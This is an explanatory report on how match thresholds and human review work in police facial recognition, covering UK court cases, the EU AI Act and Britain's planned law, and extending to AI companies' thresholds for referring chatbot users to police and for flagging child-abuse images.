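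The labels changed how much resemblance people required before calling a pair a match, but didn't make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer's impression of similarity averages 0 for photos of two different people and 2 for two photos of the same person, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case.

| Reviewer says "match" above | Strangers wrongly accepted | Correct matches wrongly rejected |
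|---|---|---|
| 1.0, with no label | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5, after the software suggests a match | 31% | 7% |

In a search with no threshold, being at the top of the list is weak evidence of a match, because the software puts someone there however poor the match. A reviewer who trusts the software's suggestions will accept that person on less evidence than they would otherwise require, which is reasonable if the suggestions are usually right.

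Displaying scores can cause the same problem. In an experiment published in 2025, 149 people acted as police examiners and compared a picture of a culprit with three candidates, who had been randomly assigned high, medium and low confidence scores. Participants tended to think the candidate with the high score looked most like the culprit. In a second task, randomly assigned biographical details that made a candidate seem guilty also swayed them. The participants weren't professional examiners, so the size of the effect may differ in a police unit. Still, a unit loses little by hiding scores and case details until the reviewer has written down a decision.

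Phillips and colleagues found that averaging one facial examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiners had not seen the algorithm's ratings, so averaging could offset some of the mistakes made by either. Police reviewers usually start from the software's list, which makes it hard for them to judge independently.

### What the British inspectors found

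In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published its report on how forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective searches.

According to the passages on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) that Bot Mutiny reproduces, some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some didn't always make enough enquiries to corroborate a possible match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Staff had also searched with unsuitable images, including blurred pictures and ones with several faces.

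These findings show that the second of the two human checks sometimes failed, though they don't give a rate of wrongful arrests. The failure is serious because only that check can use evidence other than the face. An operator may pass on a doubtful match expecting the investigator to test it, while the investigator assumes that a trained operator has already identified the suspect, so neither of them really decides whether the match is right.

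CaraComp reports that inspectors also found police didn't always log their searches. Without a record of what the operator saw and what the investigator did next, a force can't calculate how often its reviewers are wrong, so it would have trouble supporting the claim that review protects the public.

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Following that advice can solve cases, but it also adds searches in cases where police have little other evidence, which makes a wrong match harder to disprove.

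Lack of time shouldn't prevent the first check. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and about 216,000 of them returned at least one candidate. Spending ten minutes on each of those would take 36,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 21 full-time staff across the whole country. Corroborating enquiries take much longer, so every wrong match that an operator passes on takes time that investigators need for other matches.

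New York police ran about 26,000 face searches and skipped a supervisor's check in about 8,700 of them, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). A second look at the faces might not have been enough anyway. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the April 2025 arrest of Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the suspect. Two reviewers who see only cropped faces can both miss a difference in height.

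### How many false flags survive?

In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police software, 32.6% of searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match at a threshold of 0.70, compared with 2.7% at 0.80. The table shows how many innocent people the reviewers would pass to investigators after 1,000 such searches.

| Share of wrong results that reviewers accept | Passed on at 0.70 | Passed on at 0.80 |
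|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 326 | 27 |
| 50% | 163 | 14 |
| 14% | 46 | 4 |
| 4% | 13 | 1 |

Strangers who score above 0.80 look more like the suspect and will fool more reviewers, so comparing the columns only within each row would be unfair. But even if reviewers accept 14% of the wrong results at 0.70 and 50% at 0.80, the lower threshold still sends 46 innocent people to investigators, compared with 14 at the higher one. To do as well at 0.70, reviewers could accept only about 4% of the wrong results, and the passport officers accepted a far higher share.

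The lower threshold finds more offenders. In 1,000 searches for people who *are* in the database, it returns the right person 998 times instead of 990. But if reviewers reject 6% of correct matches, as the passport officers did, they discard about 60 of those 998. On images this clear, better reviewers would give a force far more good leads than a lower threshold would. On blurred images, a strict threshold excludes many more of the right people, so lowering it could help more than improving the reviewers.

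Longer candidate lists give a reviewer more chances to accept the wrong person. If a reviewer had a 14% chance of wrongly accepting each face and judged each separately, the chance of accepting at least one person from a list of eight strangers would be 1 − 0.86⁸, or 70%. The real figure should be lower, since reviewers can compare candidates with one another and the last few usually look less similar to the person being sought. The added risk is still a good reason to keep lists short.

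Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two reviewers' errors were independent, because the same lookalike tends to fool both and the second may know what the first decided. With independent errors, two reviewers who each accept 14% of wrong results would both accept only 2% of them.

Review doesn't remove bias either. If reviewers reject the same share of wrong results for Black women as for white women, fewer innocent people are affected, but the ratio between the two groups' error rates stays the same. The ratio could grow, because people are generally worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they have had less contact with.

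### Can review make a bad tool look acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because they let an agency adopt software that is too inaccurate to use alone by promising that somebody will check it. When the check fails, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of those who bought the software or chose the threshold.

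Amazon's defence of the Oregon sheriff's searches fits this description, and so does the Home Office's defence of the British mugshot searches.

However, there is decent evidence that reviewers can catch the software's errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff who checked the EU's air passenger flags rejected most of them, and West Fargo's detectives decided not to charge Angela Lipps.

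These reviewers all had information that the software lacked or hadn't used properly. The call workers could hear the caller's allegations and look up a family's records. But someone who compares two cropped faces is mostly repeating the software's task, often less accurately, so an operator's visual check deserves less trust than an investigator's check of where the suspect was that day.

But outside knowledge doesn't guarantee good oversight. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. They were about as likely to follow the advice when the software discriminated as when it was fair. Mistakes that look odd in a single case, like a high risk score for a harmless call, are probably easier to catch than a bias visible only across hundreds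 of cases.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it, before they start using it. That burden seems fair for coercive uses, since an agency can get much of the evidence from a few hundred test searches. Green doesn't propose that agencies remove the reviewer and act on every flag, which would be worse than keeping the reviewer.

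### When review justifies a lower threshold

A force can reasonably lower the threshold if a wrong flag does almost no harm to the innocent person before someone has checked it against independent evidence. Looking at a few more faces in a murder case meets this condition. Suspending child benefit and then asking the family to prove where they live does not, because the family loses the money before anyone reviews the flag.

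The force also needs to know its reviewers' error rates. It could slip test searches into the ordinary workload, some with the right person in the database and some with that person removed, and count how often reviewers accept a stranger as a match. The Department for Work and Pensions does something similar when it mixes low-risk requests into the cases it sends to staff. If reviewers accept 14% of strangers at the lower threshold, the force can put that number into the table above and see how many innocent people its investigators would have to clear. It should then check that the investigators have time to clear them.

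Human review can't justify a lower threshold when the reviewer sees only the same two pictures as the software, or when officers will treat the reviewer's "yes" as an identification. A live camera operator who has a few seconds to decide before a passer-by walks out of sight is in a similar position. For these uses, the threshold has to be strict enough that the number of wrong flags would be tolerable even if reviewers accepted most of them.

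## Who sees the error rates, and what does the law require?

Police and their suppliers usually learn a system's error rates before regulators, courts or the public do. English courts have required police to check their software for bias and to write clear rules about where they use it, but they didn't review a match threshold in either of the two leading cases. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers to declare their systems' accuracy, but it doesn't specify who chooses the threshold. Britain is planning a new law and a new watchdog, but it hasn't settled that question either.

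### Who can see what

The table gives typical positions, which vary from system to system.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its own tests and the default threshold | What happened to the people flagged |
| Operator | Each alert or candidate list | How many wanted people the system missed |
| Senior officer | The threshold, laboratory tests and counts of known false alerts | How many wanted people the system missed |
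| Regulator | What an agency discloses or an audit covers | Problems that nobody reports |
| Court | Evidence from the two sides | Anything neither side raises |
| Defendant | What prosecutors hand over | Often, that a face search took place |
| Public | Published tests and some deployment records | Many thresholds, including the one for British mugshot searches |

The data protection regulator, the ICO, said on 5 December 2025 that it had learned of the bias in those mugshot searches only the week before, "despite regular engagement" with the Home Office and police. The Home Office had received the draft test results about 20 months before the ICO learned of the bias, and the public found out only days after the ICO did. DIGIT reported that the association representing elected police and crime commissioners said it was "more by luck than design" that there was no evidence of harm in any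 individual case.

British law already requires organisations to consult the ICO before they start using personal data in a way that poses a high risk they can't sufficiently reduce. This requirement is little help when a test reveals a problem years after a system goes into use.

The ICO can also audit forces. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that its audits of five forces led to 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. According to Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, compliance was better for live cameras than for retrospective searches. The ICO told forces to check their systems' accuracy, reduce the risk of bias and stop keeping images longer than necessary. Keeping images too long affects accuracy as well as privacy, because anyone whose photograph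 stays in a database can come up as a false match. Bot Mutiny reports that police inspectors found in November 2026 that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

These audits mostly examine how a force manages personal data. Biometric Update reports that auditors visited Essex Police in November 2025, while its live cameras were switched off, and found a "reasonable" level of assurance about data protection. That rating doesn't show whether Essex had chosen a good threshold. Computer Weekly reports that the ICO agreed the scope of its first audit of police facial recognition with the two forces audited, South Wales and Gwent.

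The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) urges all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias caused by who is on a watchlist. But the ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* acknowledges that data protection law alone is not well placed to deal with technical standards. Police must log how staff consult, alter and disclose personal data, but the law doesn't require these logs to record whether a match was correct, so a regulator with a complete set could still be unable to calculate precision.

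The public sees even less. When someone requested a year of correspondence between the ICO and the Metropolitan Police about facial recognition, the ICO withheld part of it (ICO, *IC-493226-Q1V1*, 2026).

### What can a defendant find out?

In November 2019 somebody robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to New York City's police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses picked Arteaga out of photo arrays, and prosecutors charged him.

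Arteaga's lawyers asked for the search software's name, source code and error rates, the original and edited versions of the search photo, the full candidate list with its scores, and the analyst's training. The trial judge refused, but in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) a New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision and ordered prosecutors to provide the information. It reasoned that the technology was new to the state's courts, and that the defence couldn't test the identification without knowing how police had arrived at it.

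The candidate list could matter a great deal. If five people had nearly equal scores and nothing else distinguished them, the search alone would give any one of them at most about a one-in-five chance of being the robber. If New Jersey's database also contained a photo of Arteaga, the first search's failure to match him would be evidence in his favour.

The ruling concerns disclosure and doesn't set a maximum error rate. It binds only New Jersey's lower courts. It can't help defendants who never learn that police ran a face search. It also can't help people whom police stop and release without charge, because they have no prosecution in which to demand the evidence, even though a low threshold on a live camera would affect them most.

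### *Bridges*: police must check for bias themselves

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice in Cardiff, while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He argued that the force had breached his right to privacy, data protection law and anti-discrimination law (ICO, 2019). He lost at first, but the Court of Appeal ruled largely in his favour in August 2020, and the force did not appeal.

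The court found that the force's rules left too much discretion to individual officers. The rules didn't limit clearly enough who could go on a watchlist or where police could put the cameras, so the interference with Bridges's privacy was not "in accordance with the law".

The court considered public authorities' legal duty to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had never tested the software for racial or sex bias, or had anyone independent test it. The supplier treated details of its training data as a trade secret. The court understood why, but ruled that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier. They also could not rely on the officer who checked each match, since people make mistakes too. The court found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software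 was biased.

According to the judgment, manufacturers generally suggest a match threshold, which most customers can change. The judges did not assess whether South Wales had chosen the right one.

The ruling still affects thresholds indirectly, because a force can't investigate bias properly without looking at errors at the setting it uses. NPL (2026) describes its test of Corsight's software as a way to help police configure their systems. South Wales lacked this kind of test evidence in 2020. But the equality duty governs how an authority reaches a decision, not what it decides. Police chiefs who read a test, seriously consider the bias and then lower the threshold may have complied with the duty. A challenge to the chiefs' reversal on mugshot searches would depend heavily on what the chiefs had considered that month.

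Bridges also argued that the cameras were disproportionate, but lost on that point. The court thought the effect on him was negligible, and that scanning many other people didn't give it more weight. The balance was "not a question of simple multiplication". This makes the cost-ratio method described earlier harder to use in court, because it multiplies small harms by the number of people who suffer them.

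In its response to the Home Office, the ICO argues that preventing many minor harms across a large population shouldn't justify intrusive technology that seriously harms a few people. On that view, solving many thefts could not justify a threshold that also led to a wrongful imprisonment. Neither position rules out limits on error rates, but both suggest that courts and regulators will pay more attention to what happened to an individual than to totals across a population. Someone police arrested after a false match would therefore have a stronger claim than Bridges, whom the system had never matched to anyone.

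### *Thompson and Carlo*: the Met's policy survives

In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he wouldn't give fingerprints. His brother was on the watchlist because police suspected him of seriously assaulting Thompson, according to the legal blog Inforrm.

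Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's later policy, adopted in September 2024. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras. They did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate.

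The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Unlike the rules in *Bridges*, the Met's policy allows the cameras in only three situations: at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. The policy defines who can go on a watchlist and requires senior authorisation. To find hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons and picks those in the top quarter for crime in each local command area.

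The claimants did not challenge the policy under the equality duty. They raised concerns about its effect on ethnic minorities, but these did not persuade the court that the policy was unlawful. The claimants also did not challenge the match threshold, and the court did not review it. A different threshold might not have protected Thompson, because brothers can look very alike.

The claimants argued that choosing hotspots partly by "operational experience" was too vague. The court replied that the phrase meant the Met's collective, evidence-based experience, applied alongside crime data and within defined criteria. In a future case about thresholds, a court might find it harder to accept the same phrase from the College of Policing, which gives no other basis for its ceiling on false alerts.

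Thompson has said he intends to appeal. Unless judges allow new grounds, an appeal would again concern discretion and would not address the threshold. The head of the Met, Sir Mark Rowley, said the judgment "confirms that the Met is right" to use the technology (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). The judges had stressed that they weren't deciding whether it was a good policing tool.

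### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and delayed parts of it in 2026. The ban on most live police face searches is already in force, but the rules on accuracy and human oversight are not.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Live searches in public (Article 5) | Police may search only for certain victims and missing people, to prevent attacks or imminent threats to life, or for suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. | 2 February 2025 |
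| Declared accuracy (Articles 13 and 15) | Suppliers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist over-reliance on it and override it. | 2 December 2027 |
| Double verification (Article 14) | Two competent people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. | 2 December 2027 |
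| Searches of stored images (Article 26) | Police need approval within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect from facts linked to the crime. They can't take a decision that harms someone legally on the match alone. | 2 December 2027 |

The last four rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. Public authorities that already use a high-risk system generally have until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes its design before then.

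EU or national law can exempt police, border, immigration and asylum authorities from double verification where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. These are the main authorities that take coercive action based on face matches.

No provision specifies who chooses the match threshold. The closest is Article 9, which requires suppliers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". These are used to judge whether a system performs well enough, and are not necessarily the score at which police receive an alert.

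Suppliers could gain influence over the choice of threshold, however, because authorities must follow the instructions for use. Suppose a supplier declares that its system wrongly matches 0.1% of people at a threshold of 60, and a police force runs it at 50. The declared error rate no longer applies, and the force has broken the instructions if they require a threshold of at least 60, but not if they leave the setting to the customer. A supplier that wants to avoid blame has a reason to recommend a strict threshold in the instructions and let customers lower it.

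The public may never see the declared figures. Suppliers and public authorities have to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but police and border systems go into a section closed to the public. Suppliers also don't have to upload the instructions for those systems. Under the Act, it will mainly be police buyers who learn how accurate their software is. The EU has been more open about its own border database and has published maximum error rates for it in law.

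### Britain's plan

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a law specifically on police facial recognition. Police use would have to be proportionate and led by intelligence, and the technology would first have to pass rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. The government would write a legally binding code of practice in consultation with the watchdog.

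The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the law will cover other public bodies as well as police, and that the watchdog will take over the work of existing oversight bodies. But the plan covers biometrics and similar technologies, so it would probably not apply to the fraud scores and record matching that welfare agencies use.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but said it lacked detail. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks who will judge whether each technology works and is acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The announcement doesn't specify who will set match thresholds.

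Earlier in the year, Webster (2026), in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, had called for careful monitoring and auditing of "operational thresholds" and of false positives and false negatives. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues went further in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*. They want the code to contain rules for changing a match threshold, specify which error rates forces must monitor, and settle which values should guide the choice. The regulator would review any changes.

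Oswald and colleagues also write that liberal systems set thresholds conservatively to avoid false positives. Perhaps they should, but British police chiefs abandoned the stricter threshold for mugshot searches. Under the proposal's risk categories, police would need advance approval for live cameras but would only have to notify the regulator about retrospective searches. Unless the code explicitly covered changes to retrospective searches, police chiefs could abandon a stricter threshold again.

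Mandatory bias testing won't be enough unless the law also ties the test to the threshold police use. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the current mugshot software wrongly matched nobody at the strictest threshold, and gaps between groups appeared only at lower thresholds. A supplier could therefore pass a test at a high threshold, and police could then use a lower one. The law could prevent this by requiring a new assessment whenever a force lowers its threshold or greatly enlarges its database.

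The definition of a pass matters too. Oswald and colleagues criticise the laboratory for relying on statistical significance, because it reduces the result to a yes or no. They prefer a Bayesian analysis, from which a police force could learn, for example, that there is an 80% chance that one group's error rate is at least twice another's. Data from a small test might support that conclusion even if the test found no statistically significant difference.

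Interviewees told Oswald and colleagues that a rigorous evaluation could take up to 30% of a project's budget. This expense tempts police forces to rely on cheaper assurances from suppliers, as Webster also warns. A national body could test each product once and share the results with all 43 forces in England and Wales, but each force would still need to check performance on its own cameras.

Webster and the ICO also disagree about who should write the code. Webster wants the independent regulator to own and update it. The ICO would prefer the responsible minister to write it and Parliament to approve it, because it thinks elected politicians should settle conflicts between policy goals. The government's plan is closer to the ICO's view. The ICO has a good point about the cost ratio, which is a value judgement. But the responsible minister is the Home Secretary, whose department helps run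 the mugshot database. Parliamentary approval would give some protection against that conflict of interest if members of Parliament could see the error rates.

### Comparing the possible deciders

| Who sets it | Expertise | Accountability | Speed | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Knows the software, but not local conditions | Mainly to customers and shareholders | Days or weeks | To win and keep contracts |
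| Police force | Knows its cameras, staff and cases | To local overseers and the courts | Days or weeks | To make arrests and avoid scandals |
| National police body | Can pool results from many forces | Weak, since its members are police chiefs | Weeks | Much the same as a force's |
| Regulator | Can employ specialists and compare forces | To Parliament and the courts | Probably months | To avoid blame, perhaps by being too strict |
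| Legislature | Little technical knowledge | To voters | Years | To respond to public opinion |

Suppliers are the weakest candidates to set the threshold. They know how their software performs in tests, but they have no special knowledge of how bad a wrongful arrest is. After *Bridges*, an English police force also can't leave questions of bias to them.

Police forces know the most about local conditions and can respond quickly to an emergency, but they get credit for arrests, and the people they wrongly stop have little influence over them. Oswald and colleagues suggest that a regulator should not accept "arrests made" as sufficient evidence that a system works, since arrest counts leave out costs and what happened afterwards. Results are also hard to compare when 43 forces make separate decisions. In research that the ICO commissioned, 91% of people thought all UK forces should follow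 the same rules on facial recognition, but only 42% thought they did.

Letting a national police body set the threshold solves the inconsistency but does not change the incentive. The police chiefs' brief change to the mugshot threshold showed that such a body can act fast but may also give way to complaints from its own members.

A regulator would be more independent, but only if it had the staff and the legal power to demand data. Webster reports that a considerable backlog built up during a long vacancy in the post of Biometrics Commissioner. The ICO warns that codes of practice usually aren't directly enforceable, so a regulator has to show that a force broke the underlying law. Regulators hear about false positives from the people affected, but the victims of an offender whom the cameras missed don't know to complain, so a regulator might set thresholds higher than the public would want.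 Many people who are wrongly flagged never complain either, which could have the opposite effect. Gikay (2026) proposes a single place to complain and seek redress, which would also give the regulator better information about errors.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much harm to innocent people is acceptable, but they are slow. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) promised a government response within 12 weeks. The response arrived about 38 weeks after the consultation closed, and more than six years after the ruling in *Bridges*.

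Two bodies could share the decision. Parliament, or a minister with its approval, could limit the error rate, and a regulator could work out the threshold each product needs to meet that limit. Suppose the limit for live cameras were one false alert per 50,000 people scanned. Going by the National Physical Laboratory's test, Corsight's software at a threshold of 55 would produce about one per 53,000 with a watchlist of 2,000 photographs, which is just within the limit. If the force doubled its watchlist, the rate would double to about one per 26,000, and the force would have to raise the threshold. At 60 the rate would be about one per 90,000.

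The force could still choose a stricter setting, or ask for permission to use a looser one in an emergency. It would also have to report how many people the system missed in regular tests. Like the EU's error rates for its borders, the limit would still apply if police bought new software.

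## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

AI companies scan conversations with their chatbots for signs of violence, and sometimes report what they find to the police. A private company sets the threshold for these reports, and so decides which users to bring to the state's attention. In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, decided not to report a user who killed eight people eight months later. It has since loosened its standard, so it will report more people to the police, both dangerous and innocent.

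### Four cut-offs before the police arrive

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can lead to a police report.

| Step | What happens | Who sets the cut-off | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Classifiers and other software pick out conversations | OpenAI, in its software | None yet |
| Staff review | A trained reviewer reads the conversation in context and dismisses it, acts on it or escalates it | OpenAI writes the rules and the reviewer applies them | A stranger reads private messages |
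| Ban | OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the user opening another | OpenAI, through its usage policies | Loses the account, but can appeal |
| Police referral | Investigators assess the risk using "structured criteria" | OpenAI, through its referral standard | Police may question, search or arrest them |

The last three cut-offs are written standards that people interpret, but they work like a match threshold. Police then decide what to do under their own country's law. OpenAI lets users appeal its own enforcement decisions, but a user may not know about a referral until officers arrive.

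### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. She lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI's software flagged the account and staff reviewed it. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but management decided against it and OpenAI only banned the account.

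OpenAI's standard for a referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" at the time.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

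This was a false negative, but a lower threshold in the software wouldn't have prevented it, because the software had already flagged her. The mistake came at the last step, probably in large part because the standard used the word "imminent". The attack was eight months away, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. A standard that requires imminence will tend to miss people early, when police and doctors have the most time to act. It is unknown whether they would have stopped this attack.

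OpenAI's newer criteria allow a referral even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a means or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account under these criteria. The letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, says OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the attack. If so, applying them to recently banned accounts could have brought the case back to the company's attention. Any organisation that lowers a threshold can recheck old cases this way, much as Essex Police replayed its camera footage at a lower setting.

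OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds in its detection software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

In September 2026, thirty more plaintiffs joined the litigation against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A few days later,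 the province announced its own suit in California, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The company is challenging that order in the province's Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

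On 3 December a US federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of most of the chat logs by 8 December, except conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts companies from disclosing users' messages, but had failed to show that it applies to ChatGPT. The Act also restricts referrals, because it mostly forbids companies from volunteering messages to the police except in an emergency. If it doesn't cover chatbots, a company's own policy becomes a more important limit on what it tells the police.

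The courts have yet to decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report Van Rootselaar.

### What would a lower standard cost?

OpenAI had to apply its reporting standard to every flagged user without knowing who would attack, so one missed killer is not enough to show that it should have reported everyone like her.

OpenAI doesn't publish the numbers needed for this calculation, so the ones below are invented. Suppose reviewers look at 100,000 accounts a year that software has flagged for violence, and 50 of those accounts belong to people who will commit a serious attack.

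| Who the company reports | Accounts reported | Future attackers among them | Extra people wrongly reported per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a specific, imminent plan | 800 | 20 | 39 |
| Users who seem a credible risk, with or without a plan | 5,000 | 35 | 279 |
| Every user banned for violence | 20,000 | 45 | about 1,500 |

Suppose also that police stop one in five of the attackers they hear about. Moving from the first standard to the second would then prevent three attacks a year but add about 1,400 wrong reports for each attack prevented. If most of those reports led only to a conversation with an officer, many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting. Moving to the third standard would prevent two more attacks a year but add about 7,500 wrong reports for each. It would also give police 15,000 more cases to look into, leaving less time for the 5,000 that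 are more worrying.

A wrong report can lead to detention. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Experts interviewed by Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, said it was important to examine the full conversation.

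If one wrong report in 100 led to 54 days in custody, the second standard would put about 14 innocent people in custody for each attack it prevented, and the third about 75. The second standard may still be defensible, but only if wrongful detention is that rare, which police could measure.

OpenAI cited the Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals were "making a positive difference". The company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo notes that it didn't break them down by country, report the number of arrests or charges, or give figures for earlier quarters. Outcomes would be hard to interpret in any case, because if officers visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger.

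### Reports of child-abuse images

Companies have far more experience reporting child-abuse images than violence. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. It made about two violence referrals a day in the third quarter. OpenAI may send NCMEC several reports about one user or image, so 700 reports do not mean 700 different people.

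Software can find abuse images by comparing a picture's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known images, or by using a classifier to estimate whether a new picture shows abuse. A classifier can find new victims, but it can also wrongly flag an innocent photograph.

In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police obtained his searches, messages and other data before concluding that he had committed no crime. Google still wouldn't restore the account. A father in Houston had a similar experience.

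Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. The reviewers had the same photos as the software, but they didn't know that a nurse had asked for them, the one fact that would have cleared the user.

Police figures suggest that many reports lead nowhere. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 reports through NCMEC in 2024 and judged that about 48% involved nothing criminal under German law. According to figures Irish police gave the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, about 20% of some 4,200 reports in 2020 contained child-abuse material and about 11% were false positives. The rest fell into neither category, for example because the material wasn't illegal or the report gave police too little to act on. Neither Germany's 48% nor Ireland's other 80% is an error rate for the software, but both show how much sorting companies leave to the police.

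### Apple's thirty matches

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would have been much less likely to report an innocent parent. It would have compared photos bound for iCloud with hashes of known abuse images, and no Apple employee could have looked at an account's photos until about 30 of them matched.

If each of *n* photos has a chance *q* of falsely matching, the expected number of false matches is *λ* = *nq*. When *λ* is well below 1 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least *k* false matches is roughly

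$$P(\text{at least } k) \approx \frac{\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Apple assumed a false match rate of one in a million per photo, although its tests had found only three in 100 million. At the assumed rate, *λ* is 0.1 for someone with 100,000 photos. The last column of the table assumes instead that the library consists of bursts of 30 nearly identical photos, so if one photo in a burst falsely matches, all 30 do.

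| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account, independent errors | Same library, bursts of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 30 | less than 1 in 10⁶² | 0.3% |

The 30-match rule easily meets Apple's target of wrongly flagging no more than one account in a trillion per year if errors are independent. When an account contains bursts of near-identical photos, the rule gives no extra protection and would wrongly flag about one such account in 300. Software could fix this problem by counting near-identical photos as one match, but the table still shows that almost all of the rule's benefit depends on assuming that errors are independent.

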